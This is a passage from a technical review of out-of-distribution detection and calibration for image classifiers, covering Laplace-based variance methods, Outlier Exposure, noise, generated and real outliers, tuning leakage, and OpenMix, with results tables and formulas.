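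On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the none-class method had worse calibration than the other three methods. A corrupted image looks more like an outlier, so the network moves probability to the none class even though one of the listed classes is still right. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest measuring calibration only on inputs with a low none-class probability. That would improve the score but leave out the corrupted images on which the method goes wrong.

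These methods also lose the main convenience of the Laplace approximation, because they require training on outliers. Each training step processes an extra batch of outliers, which takes about as much compute as doubling the batch size.

### Extra units that affect only the variance

A single prior variance gives only coarse control over a trained network's uncertainty. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds hidden units that change the variance of the logits but not their means. Each new unit receives input from the layer below, but its weights to the original units or outputs are zero, so the network's output with the trained weights stays the same.

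Under the Laplace approximation, however, those zero weights are only the centre of a Gaussian. If the weight leading from unit $j$ to the output has variance $s_j^2$, and the unit's activation on input $x$ is $u_j(x)$, then in the simplest case, where all the weights vary independently,

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v(x) + \sum_j s_j^2\, u_j(x)^2.$$

A useful unit is inactive on familiar images and active on outliers. Because it is inactive on the training data, the curvature for its outgoing weight is close to zero, so $s_j^2$ stays near the prior variance. With $m = 2$ and $v = 4$, a unit with an activation of 5 and a weight variance of 1 raises the variance from 4 to 29 and lowers the confidence from 0.777 to 0.64. The confidence stays at 0.777 on inputs where the unit is inactive.

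Training adjusts only the incoming weights and constants of the new units. It minimises the average entropy on familiar validation images minus the average entropy on outliers. For a network with 512 new units, training took about 20 seconds.

The entropy term for familiar images rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Cross-entropy would be safer for calibration because it penalises high confidence on misclassified images. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that cross-entropy would give the same result because the predictions don't change, but that argument doesn't hold for misclassified images.

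The experiments used shrunken ImageNet photographs for tuning and six other collections for testing. The "accepted" columns use the same 95% threshold as before. The Outlier Exposure network also has a Laplace approximation on its last layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10: mean confidence on outliers (%) | CIFAR-10: accepted (%) | CIFAR-100: mean confidence on outliers (%) | CIFAR-100: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
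| Ordinary network | 74.2 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 80.1 |
| Laplace, untuned | 70.7 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 78.3 |
| Laplace, extra units | 63.8 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 71.9 |
| Laplace, tuned prior variance | 42.8 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 75.4 |
| Laplace, both | 35.1 | 22.9 | 33.1 | 68.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 53.4 | 27.4 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| Outlier Exposure, extra units | 52.0 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 58.5 |

On CIFAR-10, tuning the prior variance alone did much better than adding up to 1,024 units, and slightly better than Outlier Exposure. The units were more useful on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, combining the two methods gave lower confidence than either alone.

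The results include exceptions to the improvements that Kristiadi and colleagues describe as consistent. On SVHN, adding units to the network with a tuned prior variance raised confidence on outliers from 47.3% to 52.1%. On MNIST, adding them to the untuned version raised the share of accepted outliers from 4.9% to 5.8%. The paper's calibration results for familiar images leave out the tuned prior variance, so they don't show whether its strong results on CIFAR-10 come with worse calibration on those images.

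### Density models with a guaranteed limit

In theory, the ideal Outlier Exposure network mixes the class probabilities with a uniform distribution, according to the relative density of familiar inputs and outliers. Meinke and Hein build that mixture into the model:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{familiar}) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

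The class probabilities $p(y \mid x, \text{familiar})$ come from an ordinary ReLU network. Each of the two densities is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training fits the network and both mixtures together. The mixing never changes the predicted class.

The guarantee relies on the outlier Gaussians being wider than the familiar ones. Take one familiar Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and one outlier Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation $2s$. In one dimension, the ratio of the densities at distance $d$ is

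$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} = 2\,e^{-3d^2/(8s^2)}.$$

At $d = 5s$ this is 0.00017. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the confidence is at most 0.1002, even if the ReLU network gives one class a probability of 1. Training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one, so confidence tends to $1/K$ as distance grows in any direction. The theorem also gives a distance at which confidence is guaranteed to be within a chosen margin of $1/K$.

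A related result limits confidence throughout a region around an input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest region around each in which the density model's confidence provably could not exceed $1.1/K$, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched these regions for the inputs on which each model was most confident. For Outlier Exposure, every search on all five datasets found an input with higher confidence than the median familiar image. No search found such an input for the density model, which is consistent with the proof.

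No training or test image lay inside the regions, which indicates that the guarantee covers very little. It applies where the familiar density is much lower than the outlier density, and a photograph of an unknown object may not lie there. For such photographs, the method depends on outlier training, like any other method that uses outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the method reached an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for Outlier Exposure and 87.3% for an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 error rose slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8%.

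### An added class that takes over

An ordinary none class offers no guarantee, because its logit grows linearly with the features like all the others, and any class may lead far away. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compute its logit from the squared features instead:

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

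Suppose the leading familiar class has a logit of $4\delta$ and the added class a logit of $0.1\delta^2 - 5$ at $\delta$ times the original distance. At the data, where $\delta = 1$, the logits are 4 and −4.9, so the added class has almost no effect. It overtakes the familiar class at about $\delta = 41$, and its probability then tends to 1. The proof covers ReLU networks in almost every direction, but it does not determine the distance at which the added class overtakes the others.

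This method accepted no outliers on any of five datasets when the outliers were uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. Outlier Exposure accepted all of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ordinary none class accepted 20% of them on average over five runs on each of these two datasets, with an error bar of 20 points. One run accepting every outlier and the other four accepting none would give these figures, so the none class's behaviour far from the training data seems to depend on chance in training.

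The squared features made little difference on real outliers. After training from scratch with 300,000 web images as outliers, the new method accepted 6.0% of test outliers on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary none class accepted 5.7%. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 25.9% and 27.5%, respectively. The guarantee therefore barely worsened outlier detection, but performance near the data came from the training outliers.

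The guarantee also matters less for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps all later logits bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, though the bound may still allow 99.9%.

### Infinitely many added features

The Gaussian over the weights leaves confidence at a constant above one half because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a source of variance that grows faster. This variance has the effect of infinitely many extra ReLU units that switch on one after another as distance from the origin increases.

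In one dimension, a unit that switches on at $c$ has the output $x - c$ beyond that point. If each unit has an independent random weight with mean zero, their combined variance at $x$ is proportional to

$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The variance is small near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie after centring and scaling. Far from the origin, it grows with the cube of the distance, while the mean logit grows only linearly, so $z$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The table shows the example with $m = 2\delta$ and $v = 4\delta^2$ after adding a variance of $0.03\,\delta^3$.

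| Distance $\delta$ | Fixed weights | Gaussian over the weights | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.770 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.634 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.546 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, under the approximations used to derive the formula for $z$. The method works on an already trained Bayesian network and leaves its mean logits unchanged.

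The guarantee again does not cover nearby outliers, and the extra variance on the inputs hardly affects them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied it to the hidden layers, where an outlier may lie further from familiar images than it does in pixel space. Each layer has one number that scales its extra variance, and they tuned these numbers on familiar validation images, either alone or together with noise images.

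On CIFAR-10, the share of accepted outliers was 29.8% for the last-layer Laplace approximation, 29.6% with the extra variance tuned on familiar images, and 24.2% with noise added to the tuning. On MNIST, tuning on familiar images lowered the share from 24.8% to 3.9%, and adding noise lowered it only slightly further, to 3.6%.

Tuning with outliers slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Replacing the noise with shrunken ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the familiar images, improved detection further but worsened calibration more. Because the method tunes only one number per layer, it cannot give nearby outliers a high variance without also raising the variance on the familiar images beside them. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar data alone when calibration on that data matters more than detection.

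## Which outliers to use: real, generated, noise or worst-case

Tuning with outliers requires choosing a source for them. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise and shrunken photographs. The network learns whatever separates the chosen outliers from the familiar data, which may not help with other unknown inputs.

Noise is easy to generate and almost never contains a familiar object by accident, but classifiers rarely receive it in practice. Real photographs look more like the inputs that cause trouble, but someone has to collect them and check what they show. Generated images are meant to provide realistic outliers without collecting photographs.

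### Noise, plain and adversarial

Hein and colleagues tried two ways of training on noise. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log q_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{noise}}\Big[\max_k \log q_k(z)\Big].$$

CEDA adds a loss term equal to the log of the network's confidence on a noise image, which is lowest when all the probabilities equal $1/K$. Outlier Exposure's term is lowest at the same point, but its gradient is larger when the network is wrongly confident. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gradient on the top logit is 0.16 in CEDA and 0.51 in Outlier Exposure. At a confidence of 0.9999, CEDA's gradient is only 0.0001. This probably matters little when training starts from scratch, because a new network has low confidence on every input.

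Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from uniform noise. They blurred all of them, which gives noise some of the smoothness of photographs, and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and filled half of each batch with noise.

A network can be unsure about the noise in its training set and still be certain about an image very close to it. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces the added term with the worst case in a small region around each noise image:

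$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{noise}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log q_k(u)\Big]$$

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the search takes 40 steps of size 0.0075 in the direction that raises confidence. No pixel may end up more than 0.3 from its original value. The network then trains on the altered image. At test time, Hein and colleagues used a stronger search with 200 steps. The table gives mean confidence.

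| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Plain noise (CEDA) | Adversarial noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
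| SVHN | CIFAR-10 images | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |

Training on plain noise lowered confidence on noise but barely affected nearby images, where the search still found confidence as high as 0.985. Training on adversarial noise lowered confidence on those nearby images too. Neither method changed the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Training on noise seems to lower a network's confidence on images that lack the structure of its familiar data, but photographs of unknown objects have much of that structure.

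However, training on noise did not visibly harm calibration on familiar photographs. All three CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident by 3 to 4 points on average, so it did not cause the underconfidence that training on web photographs can. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 0.51% to 0.74% with plain noise and to 0.66% with adversarial noise.

Adversarial training also delayed the effect described by the ReLU theorem. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, though it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, adversarial training reduced the share given more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the share was still 50.2%.

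Hendrycks and colleagues tried a different kind of noise outlier, made by adding noise to familiar images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

### A generator trained alongside the classifier

If noise is too far from the familiar data, one can try to generate outliers at the edge of that data instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, motivated this with two classes of points inside a square 100 units wide. A network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square stayed overconfident just outside the classes. When the 100 outliers came from a central square 40 units wide, the network's confidence was low everywhere outside the classes, including the parts of the large square that had no outliers.

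For images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training example. Ordinarily, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real. Lee and colleagues added a term that also rewards images on which the classifier is unsure:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\text{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,q(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{familiar}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

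The KL divergence is the Outlier Exposure loss minus the constant $\log K$, so it is zero when the classifier's output is uniform. Static could satisfy that term alone, and copies of familiar images could satisfy the other two. Together, the terms favour images that look almost familiar but fit no class. Each round of training has three updates:

1. The discriminator learns to tell familiar images from generated ones.
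2. The generator learns to fool the discriminator while keeping the classifier unsure.
3. The classifier trains on labelled familiar images and on generated images with uniform labels.

The discriminator's update raises the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to argue that this procedure must converge because every step lowers it.

They also tried fixed sets of real outliers. With CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, a house-number classifier learned to reject nearly every outlier from three unseen collections. With house numbers as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of scene photographs, down from 14.0% before. Varied photographs are much more useful as outliers for a digit classifier than digits are for a photograph classifier.

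With the generator, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39.1% of the scenes. That is a large gain over the ordinary network, which did worse than guessing on these scenes, with an AUROC of 40.7%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, rejected 66% of shrunken scenes from the same collection.

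*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that, even after much tuning, the method's generator produced outliers along only part of the boundary around the familiar data. Nothing in the loss rewards covering the whole boundary, so the generator can satisfy both demands by producing outliers in just a few places.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the public code for the GAN method and fine-tuned the resulting network on real web images. The table gives the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold caught 95% of actual outliers.

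| Familiar data | Ordinary network | Trained with a GAN | GAN, then real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The last network was trained on both generated and real outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real ones. Still, the GAN can't have contributed much. It raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only 1.5 points and made the false alarm rate worse, and a different network reached a false alarm rate of 9.5% with real images alone.

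### Variety, number and closeness of real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the variety of outliers matters by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when a detector finds most outliers with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 17%, because one test image in six was an outlier. Ten outlier classes gave an AUPR of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, after which more classes barely helped. In the paper's main tests, an ordinary network scored 59.2%, and one fine-tuned with web images as outliers scored 90.5%.

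Each added class also added 500 training images, so this test alone can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of images. Two other results suggest that variety matters more. Cutting the web images to 50,000 hardly reduced performance. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images but only ten classes, and using it as the outlier set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

The training outliers do not have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier fine-tuned on web photographs became better at detecting icons and emojis, and its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. But fine-tuning on varied outliers does not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of 365 kinds of scene on outliers from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on 69 kinds of scene outside those 365. Its false alarm rate was 87.3% before fine-tuning and 87.5%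 after.

Outliers that are too easy to recognise weaken training. If every familiar image is sharp and every outlier is blurred, a network can reach a very low loss by lowering its confidence on blurred images, without learning anything about objects. It will give high confidence to a sharp photograph of an unknown animal and low confidence to a blurred photograph of a familiar truck. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this problem in text, where making the outliers more like the familiar data improved detection considerably. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it in images, where detectors overfit to superficial differences between datasets and become unreliable on data from a new source.

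Taking both sets from the same source removes many of these cues. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Outlier Exposure had a false positive rate of 69.2%. The paper's method lowered the rate to 63.6%, but AUROC also fell, from 85.8% to 80.8%. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without outliers, so it doesn't show how much the outliers helped.

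Closer outliers can improve some results and worsen others. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved on the hardest test images but got slightly worse on noise. These tests measured only detection, and close outliers can do more harm than distant ones to calibration on familiar images.

For some tasks, no large outlier set is available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where recordings of machines running normally are easy to collect but useful outliers may be few. Even for driving, where researchers have used many outlier sets, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found little research on how the choice of set affects detection.

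### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The web images used in the original Outlier Exposure experiments are no longer officially available. In 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took the collection offline, apologised and asked researchers to delete their copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it contained racist and sexist labels, including a slur attached to nearly 2,000 images, as well as non-consensual pornographic photographs. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed automated collection based on a list of nouns and said the images were too many and too small for people to check reliably.

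Hendrycks and colleagues offer a 300,000-image subset as a replacement. They removed the CIFAR classes, images with what they call "divisive metadata", and the classes of Places and LSUN, two scene collections that often serve as test outliers. The software library pytorch-ood describes this subset as a common choice of auxiliary data. But it still comes from the withdrawn collection, so anyone who objects to the source needs something else, such as ImageNet classes outside the task.

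### Outliers from current image generators

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, produce far more realistic images than the GANs of 2017. The usual method picks a point at the edge of the familiar data in some feature space and uses a diffusion model to turn it into an image. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) traces this idea back to methods that generated outlier features without turning them into images.

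Dream-OOD, an early version of the recipe from 2023, learns a feature space tied to the class names, samples unlikely points from it and decodes them into images. The thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid the labour of collecting and cleaning outliers. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the familiar features closest to a decision boundary and push them across it. On CIFAR-100, they report an average false positive rate 29.6 points below the best earlier method's.

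*GOOD* (2025) steers an existing diffusion model without retraining it. At each step, the classifier evaluates the unfinished image, and a gradient pushes the image towards a higher energy score or a greater distance from the features of in-distribution images. The finished images serve as outliers for Outlier Exposure.

These methods can't easily guarantee that an outlier belongs to no known class. A point pushed just across the boundary between cats and dogs might look like a dog. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) sets its threshold for each class so that 5% of real familiar features would also count as outliers. It then gives the class's name to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce each picture. Some of the pictures may therefore show the class they are supposed to lie outside, and giving them a uniform label would train the network to be less confident in correct answers.

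Starting from a list of unwanted objects avoids much of this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used ChatGPT to list things that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals, and Stable Diffusion to paint them onto the road or over existing objects. Since the rest of the scene stays the same, the network can't rely on the overall look of the photograph, although it may learn to detect traces of the editing.

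*RODEO* (2025) compares several sources on the same detection tasks. The table gives its detection scores in percent, where higher is better.

| Familiar data | Gaussian noise | ImageNet photographs | Generator with an outlier prompt | Outliers adapted to each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| MNIST | 60.1 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 99.4 |
| MVTec industrial images | 41.9 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
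| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 69.9 | 87.3 |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 76.3 |
| Covid-19 images | 40.7 | 62.7 | 44.1 | 79.6 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper's adapted outliers were no better than ordinary ImageNet photographs, and images from the simple prompt were worse than noise. Generating outliers helped mainly on medical images, which look nothing like web photographs. The texture photographs used by Roschewitz and colleagues did help with mammograms, but only for fitting a single temperature.

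### The classifier's own mistakes as stand-ins

Some users have no outliers and no good way to make them. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Their network has an extra output $c$ between 0 and 1, which learns when the classifier is likely to fail. During training, the correct label $y$ gets mixed into the class probabilities $p$, and a low $c$ costs extra:

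$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c.$$

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of $p_y$, the loss on that example is lowest at

$$c = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best $c$ is 1 at $p_y = 0.9$, 0.4 at $p_y = 0.5$, and 0.2 at $p_y = 0$, so the output falls only where the classifier does badly.

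A detector still needs a threshold below which it treats an input as an outlier. DeVries and Taylor chose it either with real outliers or by picking the value that best separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. The table gives the detection error for CIFAR-10 in percent. This error is the average of the share of familiar images flagged and the share of outliers missed.

| Network | Softmax confidence, threshold from outliers | Softmax confidence, threshold from mistakes | Learned $c$, threshold from outliers | Learned $c$, threshold from mistakes |
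|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

Using mistakes worsened results by at most 0.6 points with softmax confidence and by up to 1.8 with the learned output. The thresholds set from mistakes were always higher, so they flagged more of the familiar images.

This is an easy way to set a threshold, but it helps little with calibration. An ordinary calibration set already includes the network's mistakes, with their correct labels, and temperature scaling uses them. An accurate network also makes few mistakes. The DenseNet, with an error rate of about 4%, would make roughly 200 on 5,000 held-out images.

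### Keeping the test outliers out of the tuning

A test is fair only if the test outliers have no influence on any setting, including the learning rate and the choice of which network to keep. Several early methods did not meet this condition.

ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large temperature and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence. Familiar images tend to gain more confidence from the shift than outliers do. On one collection of outliers, ODIN lowered the share that a CIFAR-10 network accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. It detects outliers but does not calibrate confidence. At its usual temperature of 1,000, a ten-class network whose top logit leads by 10 has a confidence of 0.101.

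For each test collection, Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 shift sizes on 1,000 of its images, then tested the best pair on the rest. Testing on separate images reduces the risk that a lucky choice of settings inflates the results, but the settings were still tuned to outliers that a real user would not have seen. They say that the choice of tuning outliers seems unimportant, which is plausible for a method with so few settings.

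Lee and colleagues had more settings to tune, with 126 combinations of penalty weight, batch size and learning rate. They also used 1,000 images from each test collection and reported the best test result for each method. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for all the test outliers, the GAN's advantage mostly disappeared. The stricter test probably explains part of the change, but the networks also differed.

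*Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for outliers by choosing the shift that most raises the score on familiar validation images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose Outlier Exposure's $\lambda$ using uniform noise and familiar images they had altered, for example by averaging two images, shuffling 16 patches or inverting the colours.

| Method | Settings tuned | Outliers used for tuning |
|---|---|---|
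| ODIN | Temperature, pixel shift | 1,000 from each test collection |
| GAN training | Penalty weight, batch size, learning rate | 1,000 from each test collection |
| Learned $c$ with pixel shift | Pixel shift | 1,000 from each test collection |
| Generalized ODIN | Pixel shift | None |
| Outlier Exposure | Weight of the outlier loss | Noise and altered familiar images |

In a later paper, Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their comparison because tuning on test outliers was "a criticized practice". Their own work on Outlier Exposure may have a smaller version of the same problem. They usually include CIFAR-100 among the outlier test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers. In their experiment on outlier variety, they trained on CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, and they do not say whether they removed CIFAR-100 from the test sets. If they kept it, the gain from raising the number of classes from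 10 to 30 is partly due to training on classes that also appear in the test.

The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* prevents such leaks by keeping close and distant outliers in separate groups. The groups differ in size, so the benchmark also shows how methods perform with few outliers.

### Known classes among the outliers

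Overlap with the known classes causes a different problem, and we can calculate its size from the formula for the ideal Outlier Exposure output. Suppose cats make up a tenth of the familiar images, and a share $f$ of the outliers are cat photographs just like them. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal confidence on an obvious cat is 0.957 if $f$ is 1%, but only 0.70 if $f$ is 10%. A few cat photographs among the outliers therefore do little harm, but a web collection full of pets would make the network badly underconfident on cats.

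Overlap in a test set causes correct answers to be counted as errors, as with the STL-10 ships. Hein and colleagues therefore removed classes similar to CIFAR-10's from their ImageNet outliers. To test house-number classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues removed number icons from one collection. They also removed digits, and letters such as "O" and "l" that look like digits, from a set of photographed characters.

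Checking by hand is impractical for unlabelled web data, which usually contains both known and unknown classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes earlier methods that cluster unlabelled images and pick out the images likely to belong to known classes. These methods are least reliable for outliers that closely resemble a known class, which are also the most important to train on.

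## What outlier tuning does not correct

A classifier in use also makes ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a cat as a dog, and these may be far more common than outliers. Training on outliers, however well chosen, teaches a network little about these mistakes.

### Mistakes on familiar classes

Misclassification detection uses confidence to separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. Another measure is how many mistakes pass a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers.

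Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested in *OpenMix* whether Outlier Exposure helps with this task. They trained three networks on each CIFAR dataset, with and without the 300,000 web images that exclude the CIFAR classes. The table gives the percentage of mistakes accepted, with their own method in the last column.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|
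| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 43.3 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 30.2 | 38.8 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 38.6 | 45.9 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 65.7 | 71.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 56.6 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 62.8 | 70.4 | 62.2 |

Outlier Exposure let more mistakes through in all six cases. The harm was smaller when measured by AUROC, which fell by 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-100 but by about 0.1 points or less for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. The same training worked very well against outliers, for example cutting the share that the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet accepted from 40.8% to 3.5%.

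Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to compressed features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes, and found that Outlier Exposure lowered this ratio. Tight, well-separated classes leave room for outliers between them. But a cat image misclassified as a dog already has features close to those of dog images, and compressing the dog class makes the error harder to detect. The measurements fit this account, though they don't show that the compression caused the extra errors.

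The formula for the ideal Outlier Exposure output suggests another cause that would operate even without compression, because that output depends on the density ratio as well as the class probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network is given two familiar images. Its answer on image A has a 90% chance of being right, but outliers like A are fairly common, so $w$ is 0.667 and the ideal confidence is 0.63. Its answer on image B has only a 70% chance of being right, but hardly any outliers look like B, so $w$ is 0.995 and the ideal confidence is 0.70. B therefore ranks above A, even though the answer on A is more likely to be right.

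Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, make a similar argument from the best possible rules for refusing to answer. To avoid mistakes, a classifier should refuse an image when its largest true class probability is below $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of refusing. To avoid outliers, it should refuse when

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

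where $\pi$ is the share of familiar inputs. An image halfway between two classes may have a high density ratio, and an outlier far from every class may still get a high class probability. No single score can follow both rules exactly.

### Mixing outliers with training images

OpenMix changes both the labels and the outliers. It works as follows:

1. Add an extra class to the network's outputs.
2. Pair each familiar image $x$ in a batch with an outlier $\tilde{x}$, and draw a random share $m$ between 0 and 1.
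3. Blend the two pixel by pixel into $m x + (1-m)\tilde{x}$.
4. Give the blend a label of $m$ for the familiar image's class and $1-m$ for the extra class.
5. Train on ordinary familiar images and blends together.

A blend that is 70% cat and 30% outlier has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 extra class. The blends are meant to fill the sparse regions between familiar images and outliers, where mistakes are more likely. At test time, the prediction and its confidence come from the original classes only.

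On CIFAR-10, the method raised the Wide ResNet's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 93.1% to 94.8% and its accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised ResNet-110's average AUROC over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity from 73.3% to 80.4%.

The blending seems to have improved accuracy more than the ranking. Zhu and colleagues also tried each change separately on ResNet-110. The extra class alone gave at least half of the AUROC gain on both CIFAR datasets, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3% to 71.4%. Adding blending raised accuracy to 75.8%. When they used blending without the extra class, they spread the outlier's share of the label evenly over the known classes. This raised the share of accepted mistakes on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 61.8%, which suggests that the uniform label is a large part of the problem.

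However, OpenMix is much worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting outliers. With OpenMix, the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet accepted 16.9% of them, compared with 3.5% with Outlier Exposure, and ResNet-110 accepted 39.7%, compared with 5.3%. The better method depends on whether outliers or ordinary mistakes do more damage in use.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, avoid that choice by using two scores with separate thresholds. The system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input looks familiar and the other, softmax confidence, indicates that the answer is probably right. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

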